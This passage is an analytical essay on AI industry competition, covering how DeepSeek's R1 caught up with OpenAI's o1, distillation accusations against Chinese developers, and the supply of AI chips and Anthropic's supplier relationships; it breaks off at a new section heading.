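OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and published its weights. OpenAI's lead in reasoning models had lasted a little over four months, even though DeepSeek had far less money and restricted access to advanced chips. If followers can usually copy that quickly and cheaply, reinvesting earnings may keep a leader ahead for only a few months at a time.

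### What OpenAI disclosed and what DeepSeek built

OpenAI explained the general idea behind o1 in its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI trained it to do this well with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and so makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. Two charts showed accuracy rising with more compute in training and with more compute used for each answer. OpenAI also published a few complete examples of o1's reasoning, but it hid the reasoning from customers, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and kept the algorithm, training questions and model size secret.

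DeepSeek published its own version of most of the missing parts. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek's existing language model, V3-Base, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, leaving aside a separate reward for laying the answer out properly. The training method then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

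score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write ones like the rest. The model doesn't need an example solution, but it must already solve the problem sometimes, because if all 16 answers are wrong, they score the same and it learns nothing from them.

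During 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The output of the resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore trained V3-Base again, using readable examples and more reinforcement learning, and released the result as R1.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
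| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

OpenAI reported the o1 scores itself. R1 matched o1 at mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It was furthest behind on factual recall, which depends mostly on what a model learned before the reinforcement stage. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, so memorised test questions don't explain R1's result in mathematics.

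### What the $294,000 figure leaves out

Guo and colleagues put the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This excludes the cost of training the base model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million hours, or $5.576 million at the same rent. R1's extra training made up about 5% of the combined $5.87 million.

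Even the combined figure covers only successful training runs. It excludes salaries, data, earlier research and failed experiments, and it includes the chips only at an hourly rental rate for the time those runs took. Renting the 2,048 H800s in V3's cluster for a full year would cost about $36 million. CTV News compares the $294,000 with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training a foundation model had cost "much more" than $100 million. The two aren't comparable, because the $294,000 covers only the last stage of training and Altman was describing the cost of training a whole model.

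TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that industry experts doubt the figure. But the reported number of chip hours is plausible, at least for the base model, V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million.

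Later followers paid almost nothing, because DeepSeek gave R1 away. Users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from the website Hugging Face by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's answers?

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same accusation on television that month. In February 2026, according to the legal journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

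DeepSeek denies that R1 depended on rivals' outputs. Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They say some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up some of those models' abilities indirectly. Any developer that collects text from the web now faces the same problem, and OpenAI can do little about answers its customers have already posted.

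DeepSeek could not simply have bought o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid it. DeepSeek's published training method works without that reasoning, and other groups have since used similar methods to improve smaller models. This makes OpenAI's outputs an unlikely explanation for most of R1's gains in mathematics, though it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used them. They could have contributed more to the base model or to R1's general writing, where a program can't check the answers.

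### What distillation transfers well

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model, the teacher, many questions, stores the answers, and trains another model, the student, to predict them word by word. An outsider usually gets only the text of the answers, but a company distilling its own model can also use the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, which carries much more information.

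The text can be cheap. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 4.3 billion in total. At OpenAI's price for o1's output at the time, $60 per million tokens, that much text would have cost about $260,000.

DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on the same examples, which R1 and V3 had largely produced. For comparison, it also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters directly by reinforcement learning, so that the model had to learn to reason from scratch. Copying R1's reasoning worked far better for a model this small. The version trained on the examples solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while the one trained directly solved 47.0%.

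However, the distilled model scored below R1's 79.8%. Guo and colleagues conclude that improving on the best models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The test was also unusually favourable to distillation, because DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning.

Distillation transfers style and narrow skills more easily than broad knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but further tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style and little of its factual accuracy. They improved mainly on tasks that resembled their training examples. The study is old and used no long chains of reasoning, but a distilled model can still learn only from the questions its developer puts to the stronger model.

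### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. A campaign by Alibaba later in the year, as Anthropic describes it, was far larger:

| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic reported them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
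| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | September 2026 |

DeepSeek attracted most of the attention but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges reported in February. Its total was also less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to fine-tune R1. The figure for Alibaba covers May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an earlier count of 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. These counts are only a rough guide to how much a student model learned, because one programming task can take dozens of exchanges.

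The accused developers' requests to Claude give a better indication of how useful copying was to them. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines, had improved little at software engineering and lacked a reliable source of rewards for tasks such as writing. Anthropic says that Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of tools, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. A developer can thus use a rented model to judge answers that a simple program can't check. DeepSeek also asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, which partly gets around a developer's decision to hide its model's reasoning.

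Anthropic attributes the campaigns to specific companies based on internet addresses, payment methods, account data and information from other firms. It describes this evidence but hasn't published the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in making copying look important, because it supports controls on chip exports to China and cites distillation to argue that Chinese developers' rapid progress doesn't show those controls have failed.

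OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and had linked a core group of accounts to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. The Information later reported, citing anonymous sources, that new models from Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no public technical evidence confirms this.

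*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, since American companies also use distillation. Critics in the United States also found Anthropic's complaint awkward, because the company had agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over its own use of copyrighted books (Fortune, 2026).

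The best evidence that doesn't depend on the American developers is in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese researchers and companies using American models to produce training data for Qwen and other domestic models. Some used software to automate the process. The review confirms that the practice is common, but it doesn't confirm the accusations about fraudulent accounts or show how much less capable the Chinese models would be without this data.

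The founder of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If so, the company thought that copying would speed up its progress, but ByteDance differs from its competitors in too many ways for a comparison with them to show how much copying helps.

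### Papers, demonstrations, staff and theft

A follower can learn a great deal without querying the leader's model. DeepSeek's paper let competitors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, study its training method. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the version published in *Nature*, said in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which allows others to check and improve the method. Published research can help a leader as much as a follower, and a leader with more compute can apply a good idea on a larger scale.

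A leading developer gives its rivals useful information when it shows that an approach works, even if it publishes no paper. Suppose a developer has ten equally promising ideas for improving reasoning, only one of which will succeed. Testing them one at a time will take 5.5 attempts on average, or 1.5 if a rival's announcement rules out all but two. OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably saved its competitors many failed experiments, even though it didn't explain how to reproduce the model. A company can hardly advertise a new product without revealing this kind of information.

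Staff who change jobs bring knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta hired several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Followers also lose staff. The R1 paper marks several authors as having left DeepSeek, including Luo Fuli, who later led the team behind Xiaomi's MiMo models. But hiring doesn't guarantee that a company will catch up. By June 2026, Meta still hadn't held the record on Epoch's capabilities index.

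Theft could close the gap fastest, because a follower with the leader's stolen weights has the same model as soon as it can get it running. V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which would fit on a portable drive. The weights alone don't show how to train the next model, so the thief would fall behind again without the leader's methods, data and experience. Hardware secrets are also a target. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

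### How long a copied lead lasts

Measurements of the lag don't separate the effects of these channels from each other or from those of the follower's own research. R1's delay was about normal. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

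As with compute, the absolute gap can grow even if the time lag stays constant. Suppose the longest task that a model can complete unaided doubles every four months, and a follower is four months behind. If the leader's model can handle two-hour tasks today and the follower's can handle one-hour tasks, in a year the limits will be 16 hours and 8 hours. The leader's model will then be able to do some jobs that the follower's can't, and customers may pay a lot for those.

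Followers also benefit as better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that the requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. For a follower with a tenth of the compute that the leader used for a model, the range makes a large difference:

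| Compute needed halves every | Reduction per year | Wait if the follower's compute stays fixed | Wait if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3x | 17 months | 10 months |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 27 months | 13 months |
| 14 months | 1.8x | 47 months | 16 months |

Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the requirement was falling about 4x a year, and argued that V3 roughly fit that trend. As a competitor, he had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

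DeepSeek's own results can make progress look faster than it is. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months before DeepSeek's V3, took 30.84 million chip hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse performance. But V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many. Most of the saving therefore came from mixture of experts, an architecture that other researchers had published years earlier and that Meta had chosen not to use.

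Improvements that reduce the compute needed for a given capability make it cheaper to match an old model, but the leader can use the same improvements to build a better one. They prevent a lead in compute from becoming a permanent monopoly on a particular capability, but they don't by themselves bring the follower closer to the frontier.

So far, a short technical lead has been enough to earn a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold in a year even though open-weight models were only months behind and distillers were copying Claude on a large scale. Customers evidently pay for the newest model, reliable service or products such as Claude Code, and a copied model doesn't automatically provide any of these.

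### Selling the best model or keeping it

The economist Parker Whitfill and others have raised a problem for developers whose AI helps build its successors. Suppose a leader uses each model to build the next and sells access to all of them. A rival could buy access to the third model and use it to build a fourth, without paying to develop the first three. The leader's spending would then advance its rival's research as well as its own.

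Developers can forbid this in their terms of service, but enforcing the ban is hard. A rival's engineer who asks for help with a programming error looks much like any other programmer. Distillation is easier to detect because it takes enormous numbers of similar requests, and Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a rival can also buy conversations with the leader's model from third parties. The leader may then see only ordinary customers.

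Blocking customers who distill its models costs Anthropic relatively little. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, which implies $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months, but not all of them were copying its models. Anthropic was also short of chips, so it could probably have sold much of the capacity they used to other customers.

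The larger weakness is that other companies sell similar models. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say that Anthropic's restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If that is right, a developer is only as well protected from copying as the least careful company near the frontier, unless its own model is clearly better than the rest.

Keeping the best model internal would make it much safer from copying, but would also be much more expensive. Withholding it widens the lead ratio only if it slows the follower by a larger proportion than the leader. Suppose the leader would normally grow 3x a year and the follower 2.5x, so that the ratio grows 1.2x. If withholding its best model costs the leader enough revenue to cut its growth to 2.4x, the follower must slow to less than 2x for the ratio to grow faster than before. That seems unlikely when a follower can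 learn from papers, former employees and other companies' models. Customers would also move to a rival that kept selling, and that rival might then have the money to overtake the leader.

Most developers will probably choose something in between. They can hide a model's reasoning, sell a weaker version, limit how much each customer can use or delay release by a few months. They can also sell finished products the model makes, such as software, instead of access to the model. Restrictions short of complete secrecy can still fail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving the company's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos.

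Developers have more reason to withhold their best models as AI does more of the research. A model that speeds up its developer's own work is valuable even without customers, and selling it would give competitors the same help. But the developer still needs money for chips, and Anthropic gets that money from customers and from investors who expect customers to keep paying.

### If AI systems do the research

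Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, argues that an intelligence explosion would close most of the human channels through which competitors learn from a leader. Hiring, spying and studying a competitor's product all happen at human speed, so whatever a follower copied would already be obsolete. Fewer people would also understand the leader's work. Competitors couldn't hire away the AI systems doing the leader's research, and Kokotajlo expects the leader to be able to stop those systems from leaking.

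The argument about speed depends on how much AI speeds up copying compared with original research:

gap = usual lag × (leader's speed-up / follower's speed-up in copying)

The gap here is measured in months of progress at the old rate. If the follower usually lags by four months, the gap grows to eight months when the leader's research becomes twice as fast and copying doesn't speed up. If the leader's research becomes 100 times as fast and copying still doesn't speed up, the gap grows to 33 years. But if AI also makes the follower 50 times faster at copying, the gap is back to eight months.

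Kokotajlo assumes that the follower's AI would be much weaker than the leader's. That is reasonable if the leader keeps its best system to itself and nobody else has anything similar. It's less convincing while several developers are within a few months of each other and sell what they build, because a follower could use a competitor's model to study the leader's products. The follower also has the advantage of knowing that a solution exists. But it may still need to repeat long training runs, which AI can't shorten as easily as the search for ideas.

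Anthropic is far from the situation he describes. Claude led only about a quarter of the company's AI development work in August 2026, and the people who choose what to study can still take what they know to another employer. As AI does more of the detailed work, departing staff may know less about how the newest methods work, but they could still tell a competitor which approaches succeeded.

Rivals could keep learning from the leader for longer in two other ways. Selling a model exposes its outputs, however it was built, and announcing one reveals what is possible. Theft would become rarer if the leader used its AI to improve security, but a successful theft would be worth far more, because most of the leader's research staff would be copies of the stolen model. The thief could run only as many copies as it had chips for. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng,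 as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

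## Who gets scarce AI chips

Anthropic had plenty of cash in late 2026 but not enough chips. It depended on factories, data centres and power plants that take months or years to build, and other customers had already reserved much of the existing supply. DeepSeek was short of chips because of American export controls, which did not bar Anthropic from buying them.

### From an order to a working chip

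Companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google design AI chips and rely mainly on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. Broadcom helps Google prepare the designs for its chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for manufacturing. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, then mounts the finished processors next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processors working. TSMC calls this packaging method CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. The packaged chips then need servers, a building, cooling and electricity.

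A shortage at any step can leave the rest idle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company risked leaving chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in.

TSMC was the clearest bottleneck in late 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that its two most advanced manufacturing processes and its packaging were all in short supply. Packaging output should roughly double, from over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to a target of 227,000 in 2027, according to industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. But TSMC needs machines to reach that target, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) put the wait for them at seven to nine months or more. More complex chips also tie up testing equipment for longer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips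 reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation.

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. SK Hynix and Micron had both sold their entire 2026 output before the year began. Micron broke ground on a new memory factory in Idaho in 2022 and expected its first wafers in mid-2027.

The availability of data centres and power varies more from place to place. In 2024 xAI equipped its first Colossus data centre in about four months by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. A developer that wants new turbines may wait much longer, because at the end of 2025 GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, already had orders and reservations into 2029.

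| Step | Supply | Typical time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Several competing designers | 2 to 3 years for a new chip |
| Fabrication | Short at TSMC's most advanced processes | 2 to 3 years for a new factory |
| Packaging | Short, with output due to double in 2027 | 7 to 9 months or more for machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two of three makers sold out 2026 in advance | 3 years or more for a new factory |
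| Data centres | Varies by site | 4 months in an existing building, 1 to 3 years for a new one |
| Power | Long queues for turbines and grid connections | Months to several years |

These delays limit how quickly a developer can turn its earnings into more chips. If packaging output doubles in 2027, a developer that wants three times as many chips must take a larger share of the supply or wait for chips that do more work per wafer.

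### How suppliers ration chips

If suppliers auctioned a fixed number of chips, the highest earner could outbid its rivals for some of their share. Suppose 30 chips are for sale, and a leader spends $20 and a follower $10, so each chip costs $1. If the leader doubles its budget to $40, the price rises to $1.67. The leader now gets 24 chips instead of 20, and the follower gets 6 instead of 10. The leader's advantage grows from 2:1 to 4:1, mainly because the follower lost chips. The supplier earns the leader's extra $20 while selling the same number of chips.

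TSMC's prices have risen much less than they would in an auction. According to Tom's Hardware, the company is considering increases of up to 20% for packaging and 5% to 10% for advanced wafers, with extra charges for customers who want more than their allocation. By July 2026, TSMC's estimate of the equipment it would need to meet demand had nearly doubled. These price increases would probably still leave many customers wanting more chips than they could get, so who receives them depends on factors other than price.

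Buyers can secure scarce chips by paying early. In 2005 Apple agreed to pay several makers of flash memory $1.25 billion in advance, which secured supplies for its iPod for years. Nvidia reserves capacity on a larger scale and had about $50 billion of commitments to its suppliers in October 2025. A developer that buys or rents Nvidia's chips benefits from those reservations, while one that designs its own chips has to secure manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

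Long contracts do much the same for developers. Anthropic's deal with Google reportedly covers up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Google and Broadcom between 2027 and 2031, and up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon over ten years. Together, the Broadcom and Amazon deals could provide more than four times the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but most of it will take years to arrive.

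Suppliers must believe that a customer will be able to pay. thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. Broadcom therefore promises to cover losses on debt taken on by a company set up to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the first of these deals raised $35 billion and that Broadcom later announced another worth $63 billion. A developer with weaker credit than its rivals can still get chips this way if a supplier wants its business enough.

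Suppliers have some freedom to choose which customers get chips. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to dinner and begged him to take more of their money. Huang has said that Nvidia tries to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres aren't ready. Under that policy, a developer with land and power can get chips before a richer developer that lacks land or power.

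TSMC faces similar choices. Nvidia and Apple receive most of its advanced capacity, but Chen reports that Amazon's allocation recently grew as it brought more chip designs to production. In October 2026 an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, whether the company would help customers who had chosen Intel's competing packaging and then couldn't get enough of it. Wei said it would, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. TSMC may gain more by winning these customers back than by using the shortage to punish them.

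Google has to decide how many TPUs to keep for its own Gemini models and how many to rent to rivals such as Anthropic.

### Each developer's share of the world's compute

The companies that own most AI chips don't always build the best models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, while Google's AI researchers can't use much of the compute Google owns.

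Epoch compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Its estimates for the end of 2025 give a rough picture:

| Company | Estimated compute, in millions of H100-equivalents | Owned or used |
|---|---|---|
| Google | More than any other company | Owned |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | Owned |
| Amazon | About 2.5 | Owned |
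| Meta | About 2.25 | Owned |
| Oracle | Just over 1 | Owned |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 | Used |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 | Used |

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle come from a longform.social article that relays Epoch AI's data. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*, which also estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's compute. Combining these estimates gives a world total of very roughly 17 to 20 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI would have used about 9% and Anthropic at least 5%.

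The rows overlap because most of the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to cloud companies. The figures are also almost a year old. In mid-2026, Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX alone covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Those would have added roughly a third to a stock of 1 million H100-equivalents, or more if many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100.

Each developer used less than a tenth of the world's compute, so both could grow by taking chips from advertising, ordinary cloud computing and smaller AI companies before they had to take them from each other. But moving those chips isn't easy when their owners have long contracts or more profitable uses for them.

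### Why a monopoly can outbid a newcomer

*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) shows why a monopolist might buy something mainly to keep it from a competitor. The paper's example is a patent, but the argument also applies to a batch of chips that a newcomer needs to enter the market.

Suppose a monopoly earns 10, but it and a newcomer would each earn 3 if the newcomer got the chips it needs to enter. Keeping the chips away from the newcomer saves the monopoly 7, so it will pay up to 7 for them. The newcomer will pay at most 3, so the monopoly wins the chips for slightly more than 3, even if it has no use for them. The monopoly will outbid the newcomer whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined, as it does here with 10 against 6.

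The advantage is much weaker when more chips keep arriving. If three batches are sold, each enough for one newcomer, the monopoly has to buy all three to stay a monopoly. At slightly more than 3 each, that costs over 9 and leaves it with less than 1. It would earn 3 if it let one competitor in and nobody else followed. *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations* (Krishna, 1993) analysed sales like these and found that a monopoly need not survive them. TSMC's plan to double its packaging output would make it even harder to buy up the supply.

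No AI developer has a monopoly to protect, so the current leader has no special reason to pay more for chips than its rivals. If two established developers each earn 3, and whichever gets the next batch of chips will drive the other out and earn 10, both will pay up to 10 for it. When there are several developers, a company that outbids one rival also helps the others, which pay nothing. If Anthropic kept chips from OpenAI, for example, Google would also face a weaker competitor.

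Pre-emptive buying is hard to identify because a developer that earns more from each chip may outbid its rivals without intending to shut them out. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, which press reports put at about 40% of world production. Deliveries on that scale would leave much less for everyone else, but OpenAI also planned data centres that would need enormous amounts of memory. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX likewise took chips from a competing developer, but Anthropic needed them for its own customers at the time.

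### Why suppliers might keep several customers

A chip supplier with two customers can raise the price it charges one by threatening to sell to the other. It has to consider that it will no longer be able to do this once the newcomer is gone and only one customer remains.

Suppose a chip supplier can capture 80% of its customers' profits when two of them compete for its chips, but only 40% when one is left. If the two customers earn 3 each, the supplier gets 4.8. If one becomes a monopoly and earns 10, the supplier gets only 4, so it does better by keeping both in business. But if it could still capture 60% from a single customer, it would get 6 and do better with the monopoly. A dominant customer is therefore less of a threat to a supplier that is almost impossible to replace, such as TSMC, than to a supplier with close competitors.

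The leader could also share some of its monopoly profit with the supplier. One customer earning 10 creates more profit to divide than two earning 3 each, so both sides could gain from an exclusive deal. But once the supplier had no other customer, the leader could demand better terms. A long contract that requires the leader to keep paying would reduce this risk, although antitrust law may limit exclusive agreements.

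Several suppliers support more than one developer. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?* reports that TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia has invested in both. AMD, which is trying to take business from Nvidia, offered OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in return for buying its chips. In 2026 it tied a supply agreement with Anthropic to an investment of up to $5 billion in the company's shares.

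These investments could help a follower stay in business, but a supplier may invest simply because it expects the shares to rise or wants a large order. Each supplier also has reason to leave the cost of keeping a developer in business to the others, because it would benefit from having another customer no matter which supplier paid.

### Suppliers that also invest in Anthropic and compete with it

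Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside Anthropic's stock market listing. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC's investment arm $500 million. They paid the same price as the public, so the deal did not hide a discount on chips. Their shares carry no votes. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the suppliers have little formal control over the company.

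Anthropic's chip suppliers own very different shares of the company. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that after the listing Google owns 13.4% and Amazon 14.6%, with notes that could raise Amazon's share to 23.6%. Nvidia's purchase gave it 0.91%. If losing access to chips reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, Google would lose about $1.3 billion on its shares and Nvidia about $91 million, so Nvidia has little reason to favour Anthropic over a customer that pays slightly more.

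| Supplier | Other roles | What it could withhold | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Investor, reseller, competitor | New capacity, prominent placement of Claude | Growth beyond at least $110bn of orders, value of its stake |
| Google | Investor, reseller, competitor | New TPUs, prominent placement of Claude | Growth beyond at least $114.5bn of orders, a stake worth about $147bn |
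| Microsoft | Small investor, reseller, competitor, large shareholder in OpenAI | New capacity, prominent placement of Claude | Growth beyond at least $47.2bn of orders, resale fees |
| Broadcom | Small investor, lessor, guarantor of debt | Further leases and guarantees | Growth beyond about $125bn of rent over five years |
| Nvidia | Small investor, supplier to Anthropic's cloud providers | Chips for those providers | Little while other customers are waiting |
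| SpaceX | Competitor | All its capacity, after notice | Up to $37bn a year |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft probably can't cut off the compute that Anthropic has already ordered. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that most of these contracts can't be cancelled unless one side seriously breaches the terms and fails to fix the problem. The cloud companies have more power over new capacity, which they may give to their own models first. A developer that needs to triple its compute every year can therefore fall behind even if its suppliers deliver everything they have promised.

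The three cloud companies also influence Anthropic's sales, since about half its revenue comes through their marketplaces. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists pricing, placement, integration and access to compute among the ways they could do so. But all three sell Claude, so a customer who wants it can move to another cloud or buy directly from Anthropic. A cloud company that put Claude at a disadvantage could lose that customer's other cloud spending too.

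Google would gain the most from weakening Anthropic if Gemini picked up Anthropic's customers. But a 20% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Google about $29 billion. It therefore makes sense for Google to sell chips to Anthropic while competing with it, unless Google expects weakening Anthropic to increase Gemini's profits by a very large amount. Google's stake gives Anthropic some protection that a developer in which Google owns no shares would not have.

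SpaceX owns no such stake in Anthropic, and its contracts are much easier to end, since either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US market regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

Ending the deal would still be expensive for SpaceX. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. At the full contract rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would provide roughly half of SpaceX's revenue if SpaceX's other sales stayed the same. SpaceX could probably replace Anthropic with another customer during a shortage, but this would be harder if demand fell.

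Anthropic would have a serious problem too. If Bloomberg is right, SpaceX received about half of the $9.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. Anthropic spent a similar amount, $5 billion, on expensive short-term capacity that quarter, so much of that capacity probably came from SpaceX. Under the terms published in June, Anthropic would pay about $5.30 an hour for each chip, compared with the $2 DeepSeek assumed for the older H800s it used to train V3. SpaceX's chips are faster, which explains part of the difference, but SpaceX could also charge a high price because Anthropic had few alternatives.

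In November Musk responded to an unconfirmed report that the contracts would end by mid-2027. Infobae says he was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. If SpaceX took it back, Anthropic would have only a few months to replace it, while most new chip factories take years to build.

Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one chip designer by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, it also leases some chips directly and places them in dedicated data centres, so that it doesn't have to get chips and data centres from the same cloud company. But TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's and Google's chips, so Anthropic would still be competing for a share of TSMC's output if it switched from one to the other.

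## Ford, IBM, Intel and TSMC as reinvesting leaders

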